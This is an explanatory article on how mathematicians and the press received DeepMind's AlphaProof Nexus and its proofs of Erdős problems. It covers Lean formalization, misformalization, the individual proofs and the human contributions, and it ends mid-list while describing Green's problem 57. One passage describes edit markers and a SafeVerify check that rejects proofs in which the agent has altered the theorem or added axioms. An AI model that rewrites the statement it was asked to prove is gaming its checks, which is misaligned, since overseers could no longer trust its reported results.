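# How mathematicians and the press received Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus in May 2026

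## The two announcements of May 2026

AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs. A large language model writes each proof in a programming language called Lean, a compiler checks it, and the model revises whatever fails. On 21 May 2026 the system's developers posted a paper reporting that they had settled nine of the many open questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. One day earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. Mathematicians and reporters soon began to compare the two results.

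### Erdős and the catalogue of his problems

Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mainly in number theory and in combinatorics, the study of arranging and counting finite collections of things. He had over 1,500 publications, according to UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, and became at least as famous for the questions he asked. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, stayed with friends, and left problems throughout his papers and letters. He often offered money for a solution, such as a token $10 or $25, and sometimes thousands of dollars for a problem he thought hard or important.

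Nobody had gathered these questions in one place until Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began a list for his own use in early 2023 and put it online as erdosproblems.com. Bloom counts as an Erdős problem any question or conjecture that Erdős posed, alone or with others. Much of the work was editorial, such as deciding which version of a problem made the most sense when Erdős had written it down ambiguously. In August 2025 Bloom added a comment function, and a community formed around it where hobbyists argued over proofs with Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the best-known living mathematician. *Erdős problems in the AI era* charts a snapshot of the database from 17 October 2026, which has 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved and 645 unresolved.

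"Open" on this site means that Bloom and his contributors know of no solution, though one may already have been published. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025 they moved 111 problems from "open" to "solved", and some of the solutions had been in print for years.

AI laboratories took up the catalogue because it gathered Erdős's questions into a single list with a status beside each entry. Without it, anyone who wanted to test a model on them would have had to dig them out of over a thousand papers. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that "labs realized that this could effectively be a benchmark". The subject matter also helped, since most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other parts of mathematics. The problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", Tao said in remarks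 that appear in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, so even a model of erratic ability has a fair chance of solving some of them.

Bloom has objected to using his list this way. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper from later in 2026 that proposes a harder and more selective test, repeats his objection that the problems vary hugely in importance and in how much effort people had spent on them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Bloom named three clear exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture (problem 90 on his list), and none of DeepMind's nine results concerns any of them. He did not present the three as a complete list, but he estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of that calibre before August 2026. Epoch AI published his estimate alongside the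 test.

### What AI had done before May

Most of the first successes came from finding solutions that had already been published. In 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney found that ChatGPT could locate a published solution he had missed. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university post to work at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more Erdős problems and partial solutions to 11 others, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* In a passage reprinted by Human Progress, the article says that AI had helped solve about 100 problems since October, most of them through this kind of literature search. At Christmas, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two enthusiasts in their early twenties, announced that a language model had solved problem 333, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had dealt with it in a 1977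 paper.

In their next attempt, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others, by 4 January 2026. Tao described it as "solved more or less autonomously by AI", but noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs. Later that month, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 conjectures that Bloom listed as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, Barreto and Price joined Tao, Lichtman and others in a paper resolving problem 1196, which concerns the possible size of sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. This result was more significant than most.

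A mathematician reading the news on 20 May had reason to be both interested and suspicious. The results might not be new, and because laboratories and hobbyists announce what worked, it was hard to know how often the models failed. In April, Tao had said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

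### Lean, and what a compiled proof guarantees

Lean is what mathematicians call a proof assistant. One writes a mathematical statement in it as one would write a line of code, then writes the proof, and the compiler checks every logical step. The translation of ordinary mathematics into such a language goes by the name of formalization. Here is an old theorem of Euclid's, that beyond any given number there is a larger prime:

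```lean
theorem bigger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  sorry
```

The first line means that for every natural number n there is a prime p greater than n. In the second line, `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof. Lean compiles the file anyway, with a warning, so people can write down and share a statement before anyone can prove it. To complete the proof, a person or a program has to replace `sorry` with steps that Lean accepts. Euclid's idea works here. If you multiply together all the numbers from 1 to n and add 1, any prime factor of the result must be greater than n, because dividing the result by any number from 2 to n leaves remainder 1.

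A proof that contains `sorry` proves nothing, because the placeholder acts as an extra axiom from which anything follows. The checker that Adamczewski and Bloom used therefore rejects such proofs and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Once a proof passes, a reader no longer has to trust the model that wrote it, only the checking software, above all Lean's kernel, which verifies the steps. This matters a good deal with language models, which can produce long arguments that look right but contain a fatal error.

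The compiler cannot judge whether the first line means what its author intended. Suppose someone typing the theorem above forgot the condition `n < p`. The statement would then be that some prime number exists. A program could offer the number 2, and Lean would accept the proof, which would be correct but have nothing to do with Euclid's theorem. This kind of error is usually called misformalization. In October 2026, the Science Media Center Germany likewise warned journalists that the AI may solve a problem other than the intended one unless the translation is right. The warning appeared in its introduction to the statements of three mathematicians, Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026), in *KI in der Mathematik*.

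The Erdős statements that DeepMind's system worked on came from Formal Conjectures, an open repository that Google DeepMind released in May 2025 and maintains with outside contributors. An entry for an open problem has a comment stating the question in ordinary language, a few tags, and a Lean statement ending in `sorry`. The collection has grown quickly, and the current version of *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau, Mercuri and colleagues, 2026), the paper describing it, gives 7,559 statements from many sources, 1,642 of them open research problems.

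Firsching and colleagues report fixing 291 misformalizations, which they sort by where the fault lay. Sometimes the original question was clear and the translator got it wrong. The two most common types of error, which together make up 83 per cent of the cases, are both of this kind. Sometimes the question was sound but left something unsaid, as when a mathematician silently excludes trivial cases that must be excluded explicitly in Lean. Sometimes the source itself was wrong. Work on Problem 978 also changed the informal version of the question. Erdős had asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values free of a certain power, and repeated attempts to formalize this showed that it needed several extra conditions.

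Human reviewers check every contribution to the repository. AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean, also regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements, and people inspect the results. According to Firsching and colleagues, these inspections mostly find misformalizations. A machine proof of an open problem, even a flawless one, is therefore a reason to check first that the formal statement matches the original problem. One of the nine results of May 2026 needed this check because "density" in the original question can be read in more than one way.

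### The two claims

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that their most capable agent had "autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems" (about 2.5 per cent), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It had also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (about 9 per cent) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work that records number sequences and conjectures about them. They added that mathematicians were already using the system in research on combinatorics, optimization, graph theory, algebraic geometry and quantum optics. A much simpler agent, which only alternates between a language model and the Lean compiler, later solved the same nine Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest of them.

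The 353 are Lean statements, and Formal Conjectures often splits one Erdős problem into parts or includes variants of it. The nine resolved statements belong to seven problems in Bloom's numbering. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were what the community had formalized by then, not a set chosen for its interest. The OEIS conjectures were translated into Lean automatically, and Adamczewski and Bloom call their mathematical significance uncertain. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledged that the price leaves out much of the cost of discovery, since they had to run the agent on all 353 statements to learn which ones it could resolve. They did report how many statements they tried, which most announcements in this area had not done.

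OpenAI's claim concerned a single problem, which is to find the largest possible number of pairs at distance exactly 1 among n points in the plane. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found in 1946 that a suitably rescaled grid gives n^(1+C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that the maximum is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that, like C/log log n, tends to zero as n grows. OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances for some fixed δ > 0. Such arrangements contradict the conjecture because δ does not shrink as n grows. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that one can take δ = 0.014.

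The model's proof disproves Erdős's conjecture but does not determine the maximum number of unit distances. The best upper bound, which Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984, is of order n^(4/3) and has hardly changed since. The true exponent lies between 1.014 and 1.333. OpenAI's statement that the proof resolved "the open problem" was accurate for the conjecture but not for Erdős's original question about the maximum.

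The two results had also been checked in different ways. Outside mathematicians had checked OpenAI's proof, which draws on algebraic number theory, and nine of them wrote a companion paper of remarks. DeepMind released files that a compiler had checked. OpenAI described its model as general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem, and said the proof came from a test on "a collection of Erdős problems". It did not say how many problems were in the collection or how the model did on the rest.

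### The order of events

OpenAI made its announcement on Wednesday 20 May 2026, and DeepMind's researchers submitted their paper the following afternoon. They described the results on the social network X on Monday 25 May and posted a revised version of the paper on 8 June. After peer review, the paper appeared in the journal *Science* in October.

The journal version appeared nearly five months after the first. In between, on 1 August, OpenAI announced ten further results from an unreleased model, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. On the night of 6 to 7 October it released another batch of proofs, shortly before the Science Media Center published its experts' views of AlphaProof Nexus on 8 October. Mathematicians who judged the DeepMind paper in May were comparing its nine proofs with problem 728, problem 1196 and the unit distance disproof, but by October there were far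 stronger results to compare them with.

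## What the nine Erdős results settled

Some of the nine proofs that AlphaProof Nexus produced answer an entry in Bloom's catalogue completely. Others answer one part of an entry that is otherwise still open, or a variant of the main question. The table lists all nine in the order of Bloom's numbering.

| Entry | Year | Subject | Relation to the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 1970 | Sets in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones | One of three questions |
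| 12(ii) | 1970 | The same sets | One of three questions |
| 26 | 1995 | Multiples of the numbers in a shifted set | Variant that Erdős did not pose |
| 125 | 1996 | Sums of numbers with restricted digits | Main question, for lower density |
| 138 | 1981 | Evenly spaced numbers of one colour | Variant of the main problem |
| 152 | 1994 | Sets whose pairwise sums are all different | Main question |
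| 741(i) | 1994 | Splitting a set in two while keeping many sums | First part |
| 741(ii) | 1994 | Sets that no split divides evenly | Second part |
| 846 | 1992 | Points in the plane, few of them in line | Main question |

DeepMind's researchers had posted most of these proofs in the comment threads of Bloom's site before their paper came out. The results also went into a wiki where Tao and others track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Readers of the threads soon found earlier work relevant to some of the proofs, and Tsoukalas and colleagues report several of these comments alongside the proofs in their supplementary text.

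### Problem 12 and the 56 years

In 1970 Erdős and András Sárközy studied infinite sets of positive whole numbers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones. A set containing 3, 4 and 5 breaks the rule, because 3 divides 4 + 5. The rule tends to keep a set thin, and they wanted to know how thin. Part (i) of the problem is whether such a set can have at least a fixed multiple of √N elements up to N, for every large N. Part (ii) is whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every such set has fewer than N^(1−c) elements up to N for infinitely many N.

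The agent answered yes to part (i) and no to part (ii). It proved that for any c > 0, some set obeys the rule and, for every large N, has at least N^(1−c) elements up to N. Taking c = 1/2 in this result also settles part (i), but the agent proved the two parts separately because Formal Conjectures lists them as two statements. Parts (i) and (ii) are the "two questions that had been open for 56 years" in the paper's introduction.

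Both sets consist of widely spaced blocks of numbers, each with its own odd prime. Every number in a block is a multiple of that block's prime and leaves remainder 1 when divided by the prime of any earlier block. (The Chinese remainder theorem, a standard result on combining remainders, guarantees that such numbers exist.) Suppose a is in the block with prime p, and at least one of the larger numbers b and c is in a later block. Then b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by p. Since a is a multiple of p, it cannot divide b + c.

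In the remaining case, all three numbers lie in the same block. The blocks are so narrow that b + c is less than 3a, so the only multiple of a it could equal is 2a. To rule out b + c = 2a, the agent filled each block with numbers no three of which are evenly spaced. In part (ii) it used a construction by Felix Behrend, which treats the digits of a number as coordinates and keeps only the numbers whose points lie on one sphere.

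None of this was needed. Since b and c are both larger than a, their sum is larger than 2a, and it falls strictly between 2a and 3a without any condition on spacing. Filling each block with every number that has the right remainders would make the proof shorter and the set denser. Lean accepted the longer argument because it is correct, and the compiler does not check whether each step is necessary.

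Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that, after the proofs became public, someone noticed that a minor adjustment to the construction in Erdős and Sárközy's original 1970 paper would answer both questions. The 56 years the questions stayed open are therefore a poor measure of their difficulty, although other mathematicians had worked on these sets and obtained partial results, among them Tomasz Schoen in 2001 and Christian Elsholtz and Stefan Planitzer in 2016. The third question in the entry, whether the reciprocals of the elements of such a set can add up to infinity, is still open and seems difficult to the DeepMind researchers.

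### Problem 125: sums of restricted digits

Set A consists of the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1: 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27 and so on. Set B follows the same rule in base 4: 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64 and so on. A + B is the set of all sums of a number from A and a number from B. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked in 1996 whether A + B has positive density, meaning that it contains a positive proportion of all whole numbers.

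There was good reason to expect that it does. A has 2^k members below 3^k, so it has about N^0.63 members up to N, where 0.63 is log 2 / log 3. B has 2^k members below 4^k, which gives about N^0.5. That makes about N^1.13 pairs, more than the N numbers to be covered, so if the sums were spread evenly, a typical number would be a sum in many ways. The small cases are also encouraging, since every number from 0 to 61 is a sum of this kind. Hasler and Melfi attribute the conjecture that the density is positive to Erdős in *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4* (2024).

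Counting pairs can mislead, however. A copy of Bloom's entry on primereboot.pages.dev, last checked in January 2026, describes the problem as it stood before the agent's proof. The 1996 question was more general and covered any collection of bases whose exponents add up to more than 1. Giuseppe Melfi had found a counterexample in the bases 3, 9 and 81, where the exponents add up to 1.10 but the density is zero. All three are powers of 3, so the digits line up when the numbers are added. Each group of four base-3 digits can be filled in only 48 of the 81 ways needed to reach every number. Melfi suggested that the density might still be positive whenever no two bases share a factor, as with 3 and 4.

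For 3 and 4 themselves, Melfi showed in 2001 that A + B has at least about x^0.965 members up to x, and Hasler and Melfi raised the exponent to 0.9777. They also proved that the lower density of A + B is at most 1015/1458, or about 0.696. The lower density is the lowest value that the proportion of numbers up to x belonging to the set keeps coming close to as x grows. The upper density is the highest such value, and a set has an ordinary density only if the two are equal. The agent proved that the lower density of A + B is zero.

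Its argument starts from 62, the first number that is not a sum. The largest member of A below 81 = 3^4 is 40, and the largest member of B below 64 = 4^3 is 21. Together they make 61, and the next sum is 64. In general, the members of A below 3^k are less than half of 3^k, and the members of B below 4^m are less than a third of 4^m. When 3^k and 4^m are both close to some value M, the sums of these members stop at about 5/6 of M, so about the last sixth of the numbers before M are not sums. For example, 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256, and none of the numbers from 207 to 242 belongs to A + B.

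A gap of this kind only brings the proportion at M down to about 5/6. To get to zero, the agent had to show that the gaps compound:

1. Take a sum a + b, and split off the last k base-3 digits of a and the last m base-4 digits of b. Then a = 3^k·a′ + a″ and b = 4^m·b′ + b″, where a′ is again in A and b′ is again in B.
2. If 3^k and 4^m are both close to M, then a + b is close to M·(a′ + b′) plus the remainder a″ + b″, and the remainder is at most about 5/6 of M.
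3. Every sum up to M·N therefore comes from a smaller sum a′ + b′ up to N, together with a remainder that can take only about 5M/6 values. The proportion of sums up to M·N is at most about 5/6 of the proportion up to N.
4. Start again from M·N in place of N, with a new and closer pair of powers, and the proportion shrinks once more.

Treating 3^k and 4^m as equal introduces an error that grows with N, so each round needs a pair of powers close enough for the current N. Such a pair always exists because log 4 / log 3 is irrational, which means the ratio 3^k / 4^m can be made arbitrarily close to 1. The written proof uses the more conservative factor 0.99 instead of 5/6. After r rounds the proportion is at most 0.99^r, which tends to zero.

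The agent's proof is short, but it changes what was known more than the proofs for problem 12 do. It lowers the bound on the lower density from 0.696 to zero, the smallest possible value, and refutes both the original conjecture and Melfi's amended version. The powers of 3 and 4 come arbitrarily close and open gaps at every scale because they never line up exactly, a property that had seemed to protect this pair. The proof is compatible with the earlier growth estimates, since a set can have x^0.9777 members up to x and still have density zero.

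The result leaves open whether the upper density of A + B is also zero, as the discussion on Bloom's site brought out. If it is, the set has density zero; otherwise its density is undefined.

### Problem 138: a variant of a prize problem

Suppose someone colours each of the numbers 1, 2, 3, …, N either red or blue. If N is large enough, some k evenly spaced numbers must have the same colour. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which this is certain. W(3) is 9. Colouring the numbers from 1 to 8 red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue avoids three evenly spaced numbers of one colour, but no colouring of the numbers from 1 to 9 does. The next values are W(4) = 35, W(5) = 178 and W(6) = 1132, which Simon Fraser University's online notes give as the largest value anyone has computed.

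In 1981 Erdős asked whether the difference W(k+1) − W(k) tends to infinity. The agent proved that it does, by showing that W(k+1) ≥ W(k) + k.

The proof takes two paragraphs. It starts with a colouring of the numbers up to W(k) − 1 that has no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour, and adds k new numbers one at a time. Each new number becomes red unless that would complete k+1 evenly spaced red numbers, in which case it becomes blue. The method fails only if some new number x would complete both a red progression with step r and a blue progression with step s.

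Such an x cannot exist. Each of these progressions already has k terms before x, and the original stretch contains no k evenly spaced numbers of one colour, so the last term before x must be one of the new numbers. There are only k new numbers, so r and s are both at most k − 1. Going back s steps from x along the red progression leads to x − rs, which must be red. Going back r steps along the blue progression leads to the same number, which must be blue. This is a contradiction, so one of the two colours was available for x. All k new numbers can therefore be added safely, and W(k+1) is at least W(k) + k.

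With k = 3, the method extends the eight-number pattern above to eleven numbers without four evenly spaced ones of the same colour, so W(4) is at least 12. The true value is 35. The differences between successive known values are 26, 143 and 954, while the inequality guarantees only 3, 4 and 5. Adding up the guaranteed differences gives growth of about k²/2, far below the bound of a constant times 2^k that Kozik and Shabanov had already proved. Their bound showed that the differences had to be very large on average but left open whether a small one could still occur occasionally, which the agent ruled out.

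The main problem is how fast W(k) grows. According to a copy of Bloom's entry on primereboot.pages.dev, Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof that W(k)^(1/k) tends to infinity, which would mean that W(k) outgrows every exponential, such as 10^k or 1000^k. The gap between the known lower bound of about 2^k and the best upper bound, 2^2^2^2^2^(k+9), which Timothy Gowers proved in 2001, is enormous. An inequality that adds k at each step has no bearing on this problem, and it does not settle the other question Erdős raised in 1981, whether the ratio W(k+1)/W(k) tends to infinity. MathWorld, citing Bloom's page as of 26 October 2026, still presents the growth of W(k)^(1/k) as a question.

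In the thread on his site, Bloom pointed out that the argument generalizes immediately. If W(k, l) is the corresponding number for k evenly spaced red numbers or l evenly spaced blue ones, then W(k+1, l+1) is at least W(k, l) plus the smaller of k and l. He also asked what the same idea could prove with more than two colours. A short new argument that leads to such a question has some value to specialists, even though it falls far short of what the prize requires.

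### The remaining five statements

Problem 152 concerns Sidon sets, in which all the sums of two elements are different. For example, the sums for the set {1, 2, 5, 7} are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14. Two of them, 12 and 14, are isolated, meaning neither neighbouring number is a sum. The question was whether a large Sidon set must have many isolated sums. The agent showed that a set of n elements has at least (n² − 100n − 16)/16 of them. The formula is negative up to n = 100, so it gives no information about sets that small, but for large n at least about one sum in eight is isolated.

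Here the agent compared the number of pairs of sums that lie one, two or three apart with the number of pairs of differences at the same distances. The two counts are linked because an equation between sums that are one apart, such as a + b + 1 = c + d, can be rearranged into one between differences that are one apart, a − c = d − b − 1. Combining this link with an inequality about any four consecutive integers gives a bound in terms of the number of sums, which is at least n²/2, and the number of differences, which is at most n². The argument uses no advanced theory, but the right inequality would be hard to guess.

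Part (i) of Problem 741 asks whether, when the sums of two elements of a set A have positive upper density, one can always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive upper density. (Bloom suggested this reading of "density" after the agent had disproved a stricter one.) The answer is yes. The proof cuts the number line at rapidly increasing points and puts the elements between them alternately into the first part and the second. Each stretch is so much longer than everything before it that, at its far end, sums involving older elements hardly affect the density, and nearly all the sums come from within the part that received the latest stretch.

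Part (ii) asks instead for a set in which every whole number is a sum of two elements but, however the set is split in two, the sums within at least one part have unbounded gaps. The agent started with all the whole numbers and, for each power P of 100, removed those from about 5.5P to a little beyond 11P, except 10P. Any sum equal to 11P or slightly more needs an element of at least 5.5P, and the only one available is 10P. The part without 10P therefore misses all these sums. The agent made the missing stretches longer at each successive power, so the sums within at least one part have unbounded gaps.

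Problem 846 concerns an infinite set of points in the plane where, for some fixed ε > 0, any n of the points include at least εn with no three on a line. It asks whether such a set must be a union of finitely many sets that each have no three points on a line. The agent answered no by translating a fact about networks into geometry. It assigned the point (x + y, x² + xy + y²) to each pair of numbers x and y in a suitable list. The pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3) give the points (3, 7), (4, 13) and (5, 19), which lie on a line of slope 6. In general, the points for the three pairs formed from x, y and z lie on a line of slope x + y + z. If the numbers in the list grow fast enough, no other three points lie on a line.

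The rest follows from two standard facts about networks. If the numbers are the nodes of a network and the pairs are its links, three points lie on a line exactly when their links form a triangle. Any network with n links contains at least n/2 links that form no triangle, so the set of points has the required property with ε = 1/2. But by Ramsey's theorem, if the links of an infinite complete network are sorted into finitely many classes, some class contains a triangle, and therefore three points on a line.

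This was the least novel of the results. An internal OpenAI model found the same answer independently, and Putterman, Sawhney and Valiant published a paper on it in February 2026. According to Tsoukalas and colleagues, a commenter also pointed out that the answer follows from a projection argument that Reiher, Rödl and Sales published in 2024. Anyone who connected that work with Erdős's question could therefore have found the answer already, although Bloom's site listed the problem as open.

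The statement under number 26 was a weaker variant of Erdős's original question. Erdős asked whether, for every set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity, one can add some fixed k to all its elements so that almost every whole number is a multiple of one of the results. Imre Ruzsa had already found a simple counterexample. The variant is whether one can always bring the proportion of multiples as close to 1 as one likes by choosing k. The agent proved that this also fails, with a set for which the proportion stays below 3/4 for every k.

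The proof keeps the proportion below about 0.334. For any shift k, the early elements of the set contribute at most 0.1, because there are few of them compared with k. One block in the middle contributes at most 0.2. Adding k turns all the later elements into multiples of a single prime, which is at least 29, so together they contribute at most 1/29. Forcing the shifted numbers to share a prime factor resembles Ruzsa's idea, but Ruzsa did not have to control the proportion for every k at once.

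### Results outside the Erdős catalogue

The 44 OEIS conjectures came from a pool of 2,649 open conjectures in the encyclopedia. DeepMind's researchers had Gemini, Google's language model, choose 500 that seemed interesting and suitable but not famous. Eight of these dropped out because of a Lean upgrade. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence, which catches many faulty translations. The researchers then reviewed the proofs by hand and counted only those whose statement was correct and not already proved.

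One of the 44 concerns the number of non-empty subsets of {1, 2, …, n} whose average is a whole number. For n = 3 there are five: the three single numbers, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. For large n, the conjecture gave a very precise approximation of this number, 2^(n+1)/n multiplied by (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵). The leading term is easy to understand, since about one in k subsets of size k has a sum divisible by k, and most subsets have a size near n/2. The agent supplied the error estimates that make the whole formula rigorous. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that a good part of the work lay in finding the formula, which someone had already done, and that the conjecture had probably received little attention.

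The agent proved a conjecture in graph theory that a computer program, Graffiti, had proposed in 1996. The conjecture gives a lower bound on the number of end points that a tree connecting all the nodes of a network can have.

The result on Hilbert functions in algebraic geometry is more substantial than any of the nine Erdős results, judging by the length of its proof. One version can be stated in elementary terms. It starts with two different products of the variables x, y and z that have the same number of factors, such as x²y and yz², and counts how many products with each number of factors divide at least one of them. In this example, the counts for zero, one, two and three factors are 1, 3, 4 and 2. The theorem is that such a sequence is always log-concave, meaning that the square of each term is at least the product of its two neighbours. Here, 3² is at least 1 × 4, and 4² is at least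 3 × 2.

Log-concavity fails in many similar situations, such as those with more variables, and Fabrizio Zanello had identified the case of three variables and two products as the main one left open. Specialists had studied it for about fifteen years. The agent rewrote the inequality in terms of the change from one term of the sequence to the next, showed that it could fail only if the second difference equals 1 or 2, and worked through these cases one by one. The written proof is about six pages long. DeepMind's researchers had given the agent eight problems in algebraic geometry, four of them open, and it solved two of the open ones, including this one.

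In optimization, the agent also had to find part of the method it was proving a theorem about. In this problem, one side adjusts its variables to make a quantity small while the other adjusts its own to make it large. A natural method is for both sides to keep taking small steps in the direction that favours them, but they can end up circling the solution. The anchored version of the method also pulls each step back towards the starting point. Ryu, Yuan and Yin had proved a convergence rate for it in 2019, and the question was whether it could reach the faster rate O(1/t), where the error after t steps is at most a constant divided by t.

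The researchers left the step schedule blank in the Lean file so that the agent could choose it while searching for a proof. The agent found a schedule that reaches the faster rate. It proved this by tracking the error from one step to the next, whereas earlier work had approximated the method with a continuous process. DeepMind's team published the result separately in April 2026, and Yang Cai and Weiqiang Zheng extended it in another paper the same month.

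## What human mathematicians contributed to AlphaProof Nexus

In the optimization problem, people chose the method to study and the rate to aim for, and the agent found the step schedule and the proof. Accounts differ on how much people did for the nine Erdős results. Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote that the agent had solved the problems "autonomously". According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, "humans only step in at the very end to check the results".

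Aarhus University's announcement, *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*, gives people a larger role. It is about Gergely Bérczi, an associate professor at the university and the only author of the DeepMind paper from outside Google. Bérczi was the first research mathematician to work with the system. He identified suitable problems, validated its solutions and helped rewrite its proofs in ordinary language. The university also described the system as "working autonomously over hours or days".

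The Decoder's sentence comes straight after a description of the loop in which the model writes steps and the compiler returns errors, and it describes that loop fairly. It cannot be true of the whole project, because someone has to choose a problem before the search begins.

The paper's statement of author contributions agrees with what the university wrote about Bérczi, but the wording is so similar that the two are probably not independent. Four other authors also identified problems and validated solutions: George Tsoukalas, Moritz Firsching, Arun Suggala and Adam Zsolt Wagner. Seven authors, including Tsoukalas and Firsching, worked on stating problems in Lean, so some of the people who judged whether a solution answered the right question had also helped to write questions.

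The team ran the agent on all 353 Erdős statements that Formal Conjectures contained in early February 2026, so Bérczi and his colleagues did not pick those problems or the nine among them. They must have chosen the research problems outside the catalogue, such as the eight in algebraic geometry.

### From a question to a Lean file

Before the agent received each Erdős problem, Bloom had found it and decided which version to list, and a contributor to Formal Conjectures had translated that version into Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that this process favours problems that are easy to formalize. The agent also drew on Mathlib, a large library of Lean definitions and theorems that people have built over years. The agent's successes cluster in fields that Mathlib covers well.

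Gemini chose and translated the OEIS conjectures, and people reviewed the proofs afterwards. The researchers did not report how many proofs they discarded, so it is unclear how much the result depended on this review.

A person also has to mark what the agent may change in the Lean file. In simplified form, the file for problem 125 looks like this, with `A` and `B` standing for the two sets of numbers:

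```lean
theorem question_125 :
    answer(default) ↔ 0 < (A + B).lowerDensity := by
  sorry
```

The symbol `↔` means "if and only if". Markers show the agent which parts of the file it may edit. It can replace `default` with `True` or `False` to choose which answer it will try to prove, write the proof in place of `sorry`, and add its own definitions and lemmas in another marked space. It may not change anything else. At the end, a program called SafeVerify compares the proof with the original statement and rejects it if the agent has altered the theorem or added an axiom.

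These restrictions stop the agent from replacing a hard question with an easy one, and also from fixing a badly stated question.

Tsoukalas and colleagues give an example of what happens between those markers. Earlier attempts at problem 125 had tried both answers. In the attempt they show, the agent chose `False` and passed four lemmas to AlphaProof, which proved three of them. The agent judged the remaining lemma too large and split it, separating the claim that powers of 3 and 4 come close together from the claim that this leaves gaps among the sums. AlphaProof then proved all the pieces. Dividing a proof usefully is a good part of a mathematician's work, and the agent did it here without a suggestion from anyone.

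People wrote the agent's general instructions. In the prompt for the basic agent, they asked it to prefer clever arguments to brute-force casework, and mentioned George Dantzig, the statistician who once mistook two open problems for homework and solved them. The prompt is the same for every problem and contains no hints about any particular one.

### Two readings of "density"

Each time the agent solved a problem, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original question. For two of the nine results, problems 125 and 741(i), the statement changed after the agent had produced a valid proof.

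In both statements, "density" had been interpreted as natural density, which a set has only if its lower and upper densities are equal. The numbers whose first digit is 1, for example, make up 1/9 of the first 999 whole numbers but about 5/9 of the first 1,999. The proportion keeps rising and falling between these two levels as more numbers are counted, so the set has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9 but no natural density. The claim that its natural density is positive is therefore false.

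Problem 125 concerns whether the sums of two kinds of number have positive density. The agent first proved that they do not have positive natural density. The team then amended the statement to refer to lower density, and the agent proved that the lower density is zero. The second result is stronger, because a set whose lower density is zero cannot have positive natural density.

Correcting the statement of problem 741(i) reversed the answer. The question was whether a set A whose sums have positive density can always be split into two parts whose sums also have positive density. The agent first disproved this for natural density by showing that some set A has no such split. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant positive upper density. The team changed the statement, and the agent proved that a suitable split always exists.

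Lean had accepted both proofs, and both are correct. Together they show what was wrong with the first version. The second theorem implies that even the set A from the disproof can be split so that the sums of each part have positive upper density. The first implies that the sums of at least one of those parts do not have positive natural density, which is possible only if the proportion has no limit. The disproof therefore depended on a limit not existing, which is probably not what Erdős was asking about. If the team had stopped at the disproof, it would have announced the opposite of the answer it eventually published.

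Whether problem 125 counts as solved also depends on the meaning of "density". If the team had taken it to mean upper density, as it did in 741(i), the question would still be open. Lower density is a reasonable choice, since disproving the claim for lower density also disproves it for natural density. But the team had to judge what four mathematicians meant in 1996, because that can't be determined by a compiler.

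Tsoukalas and colleagues cite the two cases as evidence that the agent is a tool for "detecting and fixing misformalizations". Its proofs did help by giving people a reason to look at the statements again, but the agent returned only a proof of the statement in the file. People had to recognize that the statement was wrong and decide what should replace it. For 741(i), the decisive remark came from Bloom, who was not on the team.

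### Green's problem 57

Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, maintains a list of 100 open problems. Number 57 is about functions that assign a complex number to each element of an abelian group, a set with a well-behaved form of addition. It describes two collections of such functions, each with a kind of quadratic structure, and asks whether they are the same. DeepMind's researchers arrived at the answer in stages:

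1. The agent solved a version of the problem in which the functions take only real values.
2. Green told the team in a personal communication that the complex case was the intended challenge.
3. The agent tried the complex case and could not immediately prove it.
4. Numerical experiments produced a possible counterexample on the group of remainders 0, 1 and 2, where addition starts again from 0 after 2.
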